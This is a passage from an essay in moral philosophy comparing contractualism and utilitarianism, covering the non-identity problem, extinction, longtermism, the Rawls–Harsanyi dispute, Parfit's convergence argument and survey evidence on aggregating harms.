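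Utilitarians also object that the trustee is unnecessary. They argue that hurting the sow is wrong because of what she feels, whether or not anyone could justify it to the trustee. If suffering explains why hurting her is wrong, they say, it should also explain why hurting people is wrong.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon does not use trustees. He limits contractualism to rational beings, because only they can have reasons to accept or reject moral standards. He thinks this limit marks a real difference, because we can hope to live with other people, but not with pigs, on terms that each of us could justify to the others. But things can go well or badly for a pig, and he thinks it is morally objectionable to ignore the reasons this gives us. These reasons belong to a wider part of morality. He admits that he has no account of that part, though he doubts that utilitarianism is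 the right one.

This seems a sensible answer about the crate, since a slightly higher price is a poor excuse for so much suffering. It helps less with a painful experiment on a hundred monkeys that would spare one child a year of illness. The child has a complaint and the monkeys' suffering gives us reasons of another kind, but Scanlon doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, whereas a utilitarian at least knows what she would have to estimate.

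The limit also raises a problem about some humans. Suikkanen mentions that critics find contractualism implausible in how it treats people with limited cognitive abilities, as well as animals. A man with a severe lifelong intellectual disability may never be able to weigh reasons for and against a principle. Most of us would want a trustee to speak for him, but that makes it harder to explain why the sow can't have one.

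### Depletion

Future people are rational beings, so Scanlon's limit doesn't exclude them. They cause problems for Gauthier's bargaining theory, because people in the twenty-third century can do nothing for us in return. But if we build a power station that will leak radiation in 200 years, contractualists can ask whether the people it poisons could reasonably reject a principle that let us build it.

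The difficulty comes when our choice also affects who will exist. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and a large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they conceive. After a few generations, the population may consist entirely of people who would not have existed under the other policy. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem, and Parfit did the most to make it known.

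*Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) discusses the nonidentity problem using Parfit's case of a community that can either deplete or conserve its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. In the figures below, one later generation represents all the later ones, and any life that scores above 0 is worth living.

| Policy | 1,000 people alive now | 1,000 people alive later | Total |
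|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 62 each | 30 each | 92,000 |
| Conservation | 60 each | 70 each | 130,000 |

The utilitarian chooses Conservation, and it makes no difference to her that the two policies lead to different people. The contractualist looks for complaints:

- Everyone alive now would lose 2 under Conservation, so each has a complaint of 2 against it.
- Dina will live under Depletion with a score of 30. Under Conservation she would never have existed, so she can't say that it would have been better for her.
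- Connor would have lived under Conservation with a score of 70. If we choose Depletion, there is no Connor to complain.

The only complaints are against Conservation. Strict pairwise comparison therefore seems to require Depletion, which most people think is clearly wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many philosophers thought the obvious solution was to give up the idea that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A contractualist can't easily do the same, because she defines wrong acts as the ones somebody could object to.

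### Complaints that come with a position

Scanlon has suggested that the relevant objections belong to the positions people occupy, whoever those people turn out to be. On this view, anyone who has to live with polluted air or a much hotter climate has reasons to object to the policy that caused it. He adds that he has no worked-out view of the matter.

Rahul Kumar argues that Depletion wrongs Dina. He compares moral principles to laws, which describe types of people and situations. We can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is, and in the same way we can ask what we owe to "a person alive in 200 years". Someone in that position would have 30 under Depletion and 70 under Conservation, so their complaint against Depletion is 40, while the present generation's complaint against Conservation is 2. Depletion is therefore wrong, and it wrongs Dina because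 she occupies that position.

Martin sees two ways to read this proposal and thinks neither fits Scanlon's theory. On the first, the type itself has the reason to object, but a reason is always a reason for somebody. Scanlon introduced standpoints because we can't know everyone's particular circumstances and so have to rely on what people in a given situation generally have reason to want. If we learn that an actual employee's reasons differ from the typical employee's, we should go by hers. And we already know that Dina has no reason of her own to prefer Conservation.

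On the second reading, Dina herself has the reason, which is that the policy makes people of her type worse off. This at least gives the complaint to a real person. But she would be complaining that somebody else could have been happier in her place, which sounds much like the utilitarian's objection that the outcome is worse.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who supports Kumar's approach, also argues that people could reasonably reject a principle that left them with lives barely worth living, even though they exist only because of it. People sometimes have good objections to treatment that left them better off. In an example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to let a man board because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but he can still object to the discrimination.

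Similarly, Dina might say that the people who chose Depletion showed no concern for whoever came after them. This complaint seems fair if Depletion leaves later people with 30, and fairer still if it leaves them with 3. It is much less convincing if they have 65 instead of 70. Kumar's comparison of positions still favours Conservation in that case, by 5 to 2, but someone with an excellent life can hardly say that her ancestors treated her with contempt.

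A contractualist could also give up the claim that Dina has been wronged. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, considers whether an act might be wrong on contractualist grounds without wronging anyone in particular. Martin replies that this looks like an entirely different theory. Giving up the claim would also lose an advantage that Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, claim for theories like Scanlon's. They argue that the non-identity problem is really a problem for theories that require us to bring about the best outcome, because these theories can't explain the thought that people like Dina have been wronged. A utilitarian can object to Depletion because it makes the world worse, but not because of what it does to Dina in particular.

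### More people with worse lives

Whether a utilitarian should recommend Depletion depends on how many people there will be. Suppose Depletion would lead to 3,000 later people instead of 1,000, still with 30 each. Its total rises to 62,000 + 90,000 = 152,000, which is more than Conservation's 130,000. The utilitarian now has to recommend Depletion, even though it leaves every later person with less than half of what people could have had.

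Parfit showed that if a larger total of well-being is always better, then for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with superb lives, at 90 units of well-being each, have a total of 900 billion. A world of 901 billion people at 1 unit each has a higher total, so it counts as better, although each life in it is barely worth living.

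Some utilitarians accept this conclusion and attribute our reaction to our inability to imagine a number as large as 901 billion. Others maximize average well-being instead, but this implies that a world with one inhabitant at 91 is better than a world with ten billion people at 90, which is hardly more plausible.

Contractualists don't have to create the larger population, since people who never exist can't complain about being left out. But if the two worlds would contain entirely different people, a contractualist who considers only actual individuals has no objection to creating the crowded one. Kumar's approach gives a better answer because it considers the position of "someone alive then". A person in that position would have a welfare of 90 in the smaller world and 1 in the crowded one, and no number of extra inhabitants can outweigh the resulting complaint of 89 against the crowded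 world.

### Would extinction wrong anyone?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can appeal only to the last two.

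Contractualists can therefore condemn a nuclear war that kills everyone, because its victims would have a complaint. But if the whole human race freely decided to have no more children, and the last generation lived comfortably and died content, no one would have a complaint. For a utilitarian, this could be the worst decision anyone ever made, since it might prevent trillions of happy lives.

Kumar's types don't help much with extinction, because it leaves nobody in the position from which we imagine the objection. Dina at least exists and can occupy that position.

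In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick for assuming that merely possible people have no claim to exist. One might hold that existing can be good for someone even if never existing would not have been bad for her. But if possible people could complain, a couple who decided against a third child would face a complaint about missing an entire happy life, and their reasons for stopping at two would seem weak in comparison. Unless claims to exist are much weaker than claims to go on living, a contractualist who accepted such claims would have to require people to keep having children until it ruined their lives.

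### Saving Arthur

Most real decisions about extinction concern small changes in its probability. Longtermists argue that small reductions should often take priority, because even a tiny chance of helping an enormous future population has a huge expected value. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualists should usually disagree. She assumes that future people have the same kind of complaints as we do and that our choices don't affect how many of them there will be, so her argument doesn't depend on the non-identity problem.

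In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. We can either remove the risk for all of them or cure Arthur, who already has the disease and will almost certainly die without treatment. Treating the group saves 100,000,000 × 0.00005 = 5,000 lives in expectation. But if we judge complaints by people's prospects, Arthur's is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's.

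Curran points out that contractualists who judge by outcomes do better only if the risks to the 100 million people are independent, because only then will about 5,000 of them actually die if we cure Arthur. If an asteroid will either kill them all or miss the Earth, there is no outcome in which 5,000 die. There is a 0.005% chance that all 100 million die, and she discounts each complaint accordingly.

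| View | Independent risks | Everyone dies or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Treat the group | Treat the group |
| Contractualist, judging by prospects | Cure Arthur | Cure Arthur |
| Contractualist, judging by outcomes, discounted by their probability | Treat the group | Cure Arthur |

The conclusion follows only if we discount claims for their improbability before comparing them. Tomi Francis's view reverses that order, so the group's claims add up to 5,000 deaths and Arthur loses. To reach the conclusion, one must therefore both reject unlimited adding and hold that a tiny chance of losing one's life gives one only a tiny complaint. Curran thinks that many people who doubt aggregation are committed to this second claim. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible forms of that doubt whether we look at prospects or at outcomes.

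Curran also sees that the argument may count against contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. By the same reasoning, the government should cure one sick man named Donald instead of making the city safe. She agrees that this is hard to accept.

Her first reply is to assess whole programmes of protection. If 2,400 cities faced independent risks of this size, the chance of at least one eruption would be about 70%, so a programme that protected them all would probably save a city. But a complaint based on a 70% risk is weaker than that of a patient who is certain to die. Strict pairwise comparison would still favour the patients, and Curran suggests that contractualists may need limited aggregation to avoid this. Assessing programmes as a whole could also allow a useless project to be included in a justified programme.

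Her second reply is that the small probabilities have different sources. Evacuation plans work, and they are unlikely to save anyone this year only because the volcano is unlikely to erupt this year. Over a long enough period, we can expect them to save lives. With the far future, the doubt is whether we can affect it at all, and a longer period doesn't make success more likely. This difference is real, but it doesn't separate natural disasters from threats to humanity, because a system that could reliably deflect asteroids seems to be like the evacuation plans in this respect.

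### Bednets

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply similar reasoning to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets). They assume that contractualists should judge complaints by prospects, and they start with Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour. You can save her from that risk or save 200 others from a 1% risk each. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation and helping Amy only half of one, but Fischer and his co-author think her claim probably wins.

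They then argue that bednets are like helping Amy and that reducing extinction risk is like helping the 200. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the largest man-made risk apart from AI, and a common assumption that an intervention might reduce a risk by a ten-thousandth. Multiplying these gives each living person a benefit of 1 in 300,000. Suppose the same money would buy 300,000 nets, each lowering one child's chance of dying by 1 in 300 (both figures are invented).

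- The nets save 300,000 × 1/300 = 1,000 lives in expectation.
- With eight billion people alive, the work on extinction saves 8,000,000,000 × 1/300,000, or about 27,000 lives, before we count any future ones.
- Each child's claim to a net is 1,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the work on extinction.

The utilitarian funds the work on extinction and the contractualist buys nets.

Rethink Priorities argues that future people add almost nothing to the contractualist's side, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist. A man produces some 2 trillion sperm and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible children. But a contractualist who condemns Depletion on Kumar's grounds can't discount future people in this way. If it doesn't matter which individual fills the position of "a person alive in 200 years", it can't matter how unlikely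 each person who might fill it was to exist. Curran's argument is safer, since it relies only on how little we can do for whoever is alive then.

The argument also counts against funding bednets. Suppose the same money would pay for an experimental treatment for one patient who is certain to die without it. His claim is 300 times as strong as a child's claim to a net. Rethink Priorities allows weaker claims to add up when the probabilities are close, such as 49% and 50%, but it treats Amy's advantage of 50 to 1 as too large for that. By that standard, contractualists should treat the patient and let a thousand children die of malaria. To defend funding the nets, they would have to count the children who will actually be saved, as Curran's outcome-based contractualist does when risks are independent.

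Present needs do not always ground the strongest claims. Rethink Priorities grants that a small risk of something far worse than death, such as decades of torture by a hostile AI, could ground a stronger claim than a larger risk of dying, though it doubts that such risks are high enough. It also concedes that work on AI would come first if AI were likely enough to kill people alive today and we could reduce that risk enough. If the risk were 10% and a project could cut it to 9%, every living person's chance of being killed would fall by 1 in 100, giving each of them a claim three times as strong as the child's claim to a net.

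## Does reasoning from agreement lead back to utilitarianism?

Requiring that nobody could reasonably reject a principle doesn't by itself rule out adding up headaches. Contractualists rule it out with further rules, such as the individualist restriction and the choice between judging complaints by prospects or by outcomes. Someone who starts from agreement but adds different rules can reach very different conclusions, as John Harsanyi did when he arrived at utilitarianism.

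### An equal chance of being anyone

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a rich man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official at best. Harsanyi thinks this is only a personal preference, but that the man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either. Harsanyi first used this idea in 1953, four years before Rawls did.

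He makes two assumptions about the chooser. The first is that the chooser has the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the society's n members, along with that person's tastes. The second is that he maximizes expected utility, so he multiplies the value of each position by its probability and adds the results. If u₁ is the first person's well-being, u₂ the second's and so on, he values an arrangement at:

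(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The chooser's expected well-being equals the society's average well-being. The chooser therefore prefers the arrangement with the highest average, which also has the highest total if every option has the same population.

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess are the only people affected by a choice among three options.

| Option | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Average |
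|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 150 | 150 | 100.3 |
| B | 45 | 101 | 101 | 82.3 |
| C | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks A, although he has one chance in three of being Rosa and living at 1.

### Rawls and the worst-off position

Rawls's choosers don't know who they are either, but he doesn't let them assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He argues that they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In this example they would choose C. For a society's basic institutions, maximin leads to his difference principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off people do under them.

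In his 1982 essay, Scanlon lists three features of the choice that Rawls thought made maximin rational: the choosers have no objective basis for estimating probabilities, some principles could have consequences that they could hardly accept, and maximin guarantees them a minimum above which further gains matter very little. The second feature is a good reason to avoid A, but the three together give little reason to choose C over B. A chooser who prefers C gives up 101 in two of the three positions to have 51 instead of 45 in the other.

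Rawls also asks whether people could keep to their agreement afterwards. Rosa would need exceptional devotion to the common good to go on supporting A.

Harsanyi objects that maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. You would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one in New York if getting to Chicago meant flying, because the plane might crash. He also imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, whereas utilitarianism and common sense favour the otherwise healthy one. Scanlon points out that Rawls meant the principle for major inequalities that basic institutions produce, not for every decision about who gets a medicine, so this example is less damaging than it looks.

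Harsanyi's reply about probabilities is harder to answer. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if she loses. Whichever bet you take, you act as if the result you bet on were at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who prefers C to B acts as if she were very likely to be Rosa. If p is her probability of being Rosa, C has the higher expected value only if 51 is more than 45p + 101(1 − p), so p must be above 50/56, or about 89%. Harsanyi sees no rational justification for such pessimism. He adds that Sam and Tess would have a legitimate complaint against anyone who chose C for them, since each would lose 50 compared with B so that Rosa could gain 6.

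This calculation assumes that the chooser maximizes the expected value of the numbers in the table, and a cautious person might not. Harsanyi answered that the numbers should be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which economists infer from the risks people are willing to take, so they already allow for caution. Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they indicate how much things matter to people. By his reasoning, someone who pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of $1,000 must care at least 1,000 times as much about the prize as about the $5, but that person might just enjoy lotteries. And if the numbers measure something else, such as health, even a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone need not prefer the highest average.

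Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls designed his hypothetical choice to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi designed his to represent an impersonal point of view. If Moehler is right, the moral ideals each built into the choice determined much of which principles would be chosen behind the veil of ignorance.

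### One chooser or three people?

Scanlon thinks Harsanyi and Rawls both made an earlier mistake. He divides Harsanyi's argument into three stages:

1. A moral principle must be acceptable from everyone's point of view.
2. It must therefore be a principle you would choose without knowing who you were.
3. It must therefore be a principle you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone.

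On one reading, Scanlon accepts these steps. If Rosa, Sam and Tess each have reason to agree to a principle, then you have reason to agree to it whichever of them you are, and so whatever your chances of being each one. But Harsanyi needs the reverse inference, from what a self-interested chooser would pick to what everyone could accept. A is a good gamble for that chooser. It doesn't follow that Rosa, who would live at 1 under A, would be unreasonable to reject it when she could have 45 under B.

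When people face a real risk, as the children did with the vaccine called Chance, we can at least tell a victim that she had an excellent chance of being safe. We can't say anything similar to Rosa, because she never had any chance of being Sam.

The same criticism applies to Rawls when he describes the choice as one that a single rational person could make behind the veil. Scanlon objects that other people's lives then become mere possibilities for that one person, whichever rule the person uses to choose. He still finds the veil useful for checking whether we have taken everyone's position seriously, along with Rawls's remark that his principles are the ones you would choose if your enemy were going to assign you your place. But Scanlon thinks these are only ways to test whether each person could reasonably reject a principle, and they don't explain what makes a rejection reasonable.

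Rawls preferred the veil of ignorance partly because he thought people who knew their circumstances could agree only on a few obvious cases. Scanlon doubts that the veil has this advantage, and says he may expect less from moral argument than Rawls did.

### Four rules, three winners

Several rules are more definite than Scanlon's. One is to choose the option with the largest Nash product, which is everyone's gains multiplied together. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) used the Nash product to represent contractualism in *Intuitions of Compromise*, where they asked people to pick the best compromise. Another rule is to compare each person's well-being under an option with the best that any option offers that person, and then choose the option where the largest loss to any one person is smallest.

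| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 301 | 247 | 153 | A |
| Largest Nash product | 22,500 | 459,045 | 132,651 | B |
| Highest minimum | 1 | 45 | 51 | C |
| Smallest maximum loss | 50 | 49 | 99 | B |

The last three rules all have some claim to be called contractualist, but they don't all rank the same option first. The Nash product and the smallest-loss rule both rank B first, but the Nash product puts C second and the smallest-loss rule puts A second.

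The choice under the smallest-loss rule also depends on options that nobody takes. Rosa loses 50 under A because she could have had 51 under C. If C becomes unavailable, the most she could have is 45, so her loss under A falls to 44. Sam and Tess still lose 49 each under B, so the rule now selects A instead of B. Comparing the options two at a time also favours A, because its largest loss is 44 against B's 49, and 50 against C's 99. Scanlon could favour B by giving Rosa's complaint extra weight because she would be so badly off. But he gave no figure for that weight, so applying his theory here requires a judgment about how bad it is to live at 1.

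The Nash product depends on where we set zero. In bargaining theory, the numbers represent what each person gains over having no agreement. If we add 100 to every figure in the first table, the products become 6,312,500 for A, 5,858,145 for B and 3,442,951 for C, so A wins. The other three rules still give the same winners. Anyone who uses the Nash product must therefore decide what people would have without an agreement. If what they would have depends on who can hold out longest, the agreement is no longer "unforced" in Scanlon's sense.

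The Nash product also permits aggregation. Doubling Rosa's gain doubles the product, but so does raising the gains of 70 other people by 1% each, since 1.01 to the 70th power is just over 2. Small benefits to enough people can therefore outweigh a large benefit to one person, which the individualist restriction was supposed to prevent.

### A formula that links three of the rules

Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules, which they take from the economist Hervé Moulin, that includes the sum, the Nash product and the minimum. The number α, which can be zero or any positive number, represents how much we object to inequality. For groups of equal size, the rule is to choose the option with the highest value of W:

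- If α is not 1, W = (u₁<sup>1−α</sup> + u₂<sup>1−α</sup> + … + uₙ<sup>1−α</sup>)/(1 − α).
- If α is 1, W = ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ.

Moore and colleagues print the formula without dividing by 1 − α. The omission makes no difference when α is below 1, but when α is above 1 the rule would favour making people worse off.

When α is 0, W is the ordinary sum. When α is 1, W gives the same ranking as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the worst-off person's term dominates the others, so the rule approaches maximin.

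With α at 0.5, W is twice the sum of the square roots. This gives 51.0 for A, 53.6 for B and 42.8 for C, so a modest dislike of inequality moves the choice from A to B. A has the highest W when α is below about 0.39, B has the highest from there to about 9.8, and C has the highest above that.

We can also read α as measuring how cautious Harsanyi's chooser is. Someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes the expected logarithm of well-being will rank options by the Nash product. A still more cautious chooser will come close to maximin. So reasoning from behind the veil leads to the utilitarian sum only if we also assume a particular attitude to risk, or choose a scale for well-being that already includes one. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the dispute a standoff. The argument for maximin is not compelling, but the simple sum is only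 one of many functions that we might be morally required to maximize.

No value of α gives the verdicts that contractualists want about cases like Jones's. For any finite α, enough small gains to people who are better off outweigh Rosa's fall from 51 to 1. In the limit as α goes to infinity, no number of such gains outweighs it, but then we must also protect the worst-off person from even a trivial loss, however much everyone else would lose.

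### Parfit's convergence argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit argues that the best forms of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong. According to his Triple Theory, an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by a principle that would make things go best if everyone accepted it, that is the only one everyone could rationally will to be a universal law, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

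His argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Some principles would make things go best, which gives everyone an impartial reason to choose them.
3. Nobody's personal reasons against those principles are strong enough to make choosing them irrational.
4. For any significantly worse principle, at least one person could not rationally choose it.
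5. If everyone could rationally choose only one principle, the strongest objection to it is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative.

The first four lead from Kant to rule consequentialism, and the fifth adds contractualism.

Suppose Principle P gives Rosa 1 and each of 100 other people 102, while Principle Q gives Rosa 51 and each of the others 101. The totals are 10,201 and 10,151. If the larger total makes P better, the other 100 people have both personal and impartial reasons to choose P, so none of them could rationally choose Q. Rosa could rationally choose either P for the others' sake or Q for her own. P is then the only principle everyone could rationally choose. But the fifth premise looks false here, because Rosa would lose 50 under P and each of the others would lose only 1 under Q.

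To defend the premise, Parfit drops Scanlon's individualist restriction and another that he calls the Impersonalist Restriction, which prevents people from rejecting a principle because it makes outcomes impersonally worse. Without these restrictions, one of the 100 can object to Q because it makes things go worse overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Parfit's conclusion is therefore modest in one respect. He needs to show only that plausible versions of the theories don't have to conflict, so he can construct a version of contractualism that fits.

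Parfit can also deny that P is better. He gives priority to the worse off, so he might prefer Q's outcome despite its smaller total. Many rule consequentialists would also say that the best principles require freeing Jones. This reply makes convergence more plausible but less useful to utilitarians, because rule consequentialism is a form of utilitarianism only if it ranks outcomes by total well-being. If distribution matters too, all three theories might favour B over A.

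Scanlon has good reason to resist the argument. As Parfit himself had pointed out, someone might reasonably accept a hardship that she could also reasonably reject, so Rosa's willingness to choose P doesn't remove her objection to it. Scanlon now lets numbers count, but he still explicitly excludes the reasons of a group or of "an impartial contractor" as grounds for rejection. A contractualist who admits such reasons may well agree with rule consequentialists, but she has given up much of what distinguished her theory from theirs.

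### Is reasonable rejection redundant?

The objection raised about the racist night shifts, that contractualists could skip reasonable rejection, applies to wrong acts in general. If you can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, you must already know which acts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies similarly that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible objection, since people can object only to how a principle would treat them.

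Critics can then say that the treatment itself is enough to explain why the act is wrong. Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and adding that the victim could reject a principle permitting it seems unnecessary. In his contribution to Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), Parfit raises the related worry that if "wrong" simply means "forbidden by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula is "a concealed tautology" that people could accept whatever their moral beliefs.

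Parfit suggests that Scanlon should make a more substantial claim, that an act is wrong in other senses when a principle no one could reasonably reject forbids it. In these senses, the act is blameworthy, the agent cannot justify it to others, and it gives the agent reason for remorse and others reason for indignation. Causing pain or breaking a promise would still make an act wrong, but by giving people grounds to reject principles that permit it. This is a good answer to the charge that the formula is empty, and it explains what very different wrongs have in common.

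It doesn't show that the formula helps us reach verdicts, since nobody needs the formula to condemn torture. The formula is more useful when reasons conflict, because knowing what everyone would lose under A and B doesn't tell us which to choose. A contractualist can at least say whose objections count and on what grounds. But she still has to judge which objections are sufficient, and critics suspect that she does this by looking at the verdict she already accepts.

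Scanlon accepts that some moral content is unavoidable. For example, he requires us to give similar reasons equal importance, whoever has them. He doesn't think this defeats his purpose, because he defends such treatment as an appealing way to live with other people, not as something they are morally entitled to.

### The differences that remain

Scanlon acknowledges that letting numbers count brings contractualism closer to utilitarianism. For instance, his method of counterbalancing reasons can lead to A. Suppose Sam wants to reject a principle that permits B, under which he would lose 49. Rosa can object that she would lose 44 if he rejects it, but Tess's loss of 49 under B more than offsets this. If only the units matter, Sam can reject the principle, and the contractualist agrees with the utilitarian. To reach B, the contractualist has to say that because Rosa is so badly off, each unit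 counts more than 98/44, or about 2.2, times as much for her as for Sam or Tess.

The theories can still give different verdicts when some of the reasons are not relevant to the decision, or when the choice affects animals. But Scanlon thinks the most fundamental difference remains even when the verdicts are the same. A contractualist asks whether each person's reasons for objecting are sufficient, given everyone else's. For a utilitarian who aims at the greatest total good, what matters is the amount of happiness, considered, in Henry Sidgwick's phrase, "from the point of view of the universe", and it is only a side effect that one person's objection counterbalances another's.

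Scanlon finds the same contrast in how the two theories answer the question of acceptance. Mill argued that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons". This looks like a fallacy, because a larger total may be bad for some people. Scanlon reads Mill more charitably, as saying that everyone has reason to care about the general happiness, just as you have reason to want a distant famine to end even if you won't benefit. On this reading, Mill and Scanlon both describe a way of living together that everyone has reason to want, which Mill called "being in unity with our fellow creatures".

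Scanlon doubts that maximizing happiness regardless of its distribution fits this description better than living by principles that people can justify to one another. Option A supports his doubt, since it is hard to see how Rosa would be in unity with Sam and Tess if they left her at 1 to get 150 instead of 101.

Scanlon applies the contrast to utilitarians only insofar as they start from the goodness of the total. Harsanyi starts from a choice that gives everyone's interests the same weight, and derives the principle of maximizing average utility from it. To answer him, Scanlon has to rely on his objection to the veil of ignorance, that what one person would choose if he might turn out to be anyone does not justify the choice to Rosa.

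## What do ordinary people judge, and how much does it prove?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what "most people" think about Jones or the swimmers, usually without having asked anyone. Over the past three decades, psychologists, health economists and experimental philosophers have put cases like these to people with no theory to defend. Most respondents would save the greater number when the losses are equal, and most deny that trivial harms can together outweigh a death. But fewer people than philosophers expected hold a consistent view about the harms in between.

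### Five lives or one

*The lifeguard's choice* closely resembles a case in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing intensive care for newborn babies. Respondents had to send a lifeboat either to five people or to one, and the overwhelming majority sent it to the five.

Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, tested the same question in cases that involve killing. A runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People typically accept diverting and reject pushing. Contrary to Taurek, the respondents thought the number of victims mattered. But when they saw the two cases together, their verdicts on the two became more alike, mostly because they gave up their approval of diverting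 more readily than their objection to pushing. Few thought the bystander had an unqualified duty to divert, and some no longer thought he was even permitted to if the one person was a relative or someone identifiable.

In related experiments, Kelman and Kreps asked about choices between saving more people and saving fewer, without killing anyone. People's approval of counting lives was much firmer in these rescues than in killing cases. When people considered a rescue alongside a killing case, they were no less willing to count lives in the rescue, and markedly more willing to do so in the killing case. So trolley cases are a poor guide to what people think about aggregation, because the answers also reflect people's objection to killing. The rescue results are better evidence, but they don't fully support either theory. Respondents rarely thought that saving the larger group was completely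 mandatory, whereas utilitarians and Scanlon both think the lifeguard would act wrongly if she saved the lone swimmer.

### Death against lesser harms

In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people doctors would have to cure of a minor cyst to produce the same benefit as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 40% answered that no number would be enough. Only 5% gave that answer when the lesser condition was a benign growth causing debilitating headaches. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, point out that this was the wrong question for testing contractualism. Someone can believe that curing a million cysts would produce more benefit and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it.

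Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, therefore asked participants to choose for a hospital manager who can afford one new operating room. Every three months, the room could be used to treat either ten patients with acute appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or a larger number with ganglion cysts, pea-sized bumps on the hand that cause mild pain about once a month. Participants either entered the number of cyst patients that would make treating the cysts the right choice or ticked a statement that no number would. They answered the same question for every pairing of four conditions. Kneer and Viehoff recruited 127 Americans online and kept the 77 who passed their attention and comprehension checks.

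| Ten patients with | Against knee damage | Against constant headaches | Against cysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 82% | 68% | 94% |
| Constant headaches | 56% | – | 82% |
| Knee damage | – | – | 86% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who said that no number of people with the lesser condition would be enough. Only 3% gave a number in every pairing, as a utilitarian would, while 39% never gave one and 58% gave one in only some pairings. Kneer and Viehoff count this last group as partial aggregators.

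The 94% is striking, but the 58% needs some care because, with 77 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The 58% also includes anyone with a mixed pattern, even someone who would trade deaths for cysts but not knee damage for cysts, a pattern that no version of limited aggregation recommends. Most participants (68%) would not trade ten lives for relieving any number of people of severe lifelong headaches, which is awkward for Voorhoeve and others who hope to let serious harms add up against a death.

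The design may also have encouraged refusals. A participant who thought that some huge number of cysts would be enough, but had no idea which, had to invent a figure or tick the box for "no number". Luptakova and Voorhoeve let people say that such a number existed but they didn't know what it was. They surveyed 446 people in the UK about a fatal autoimmune disorder, paraplegia, and a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. They analysed the answers of 389. Most of the people they left out hadn't ranked the three conditions in the expected order of severity.

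Participants advised a health service that could pay for only one of two programmes, each of which would cure 100 people. Those who favoured the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice. When the other programme treated the nail disease, 71% said that no number would be enough, compared with only 13% when it treated paraplegia.

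| Pattern of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Enough paraplegia could balance the deaths, but no amount of nail disease could | 33% |
| Enough of either could | 12% |
| No amount of either could | 12% |
| None of these patterns | 44% |

Limited aggregation is the most popular of the three recognisable views, with nearly three times as many supporters as full aggregation. But it has the support of only a third of the sample, and the largest group fits no theory that Luptakova and Voorhoeve tested. Most people in that group gave the two programmes equal priority when each would cure 100 people, usually when the choice was between death and paraplegia. Utilitarians, contractualists and supporters of limited aggregation would all save the 100 who are dying. (The 44% already leaves out people who gave equal priority because they thought paraplegia was nearly as bad as death.)

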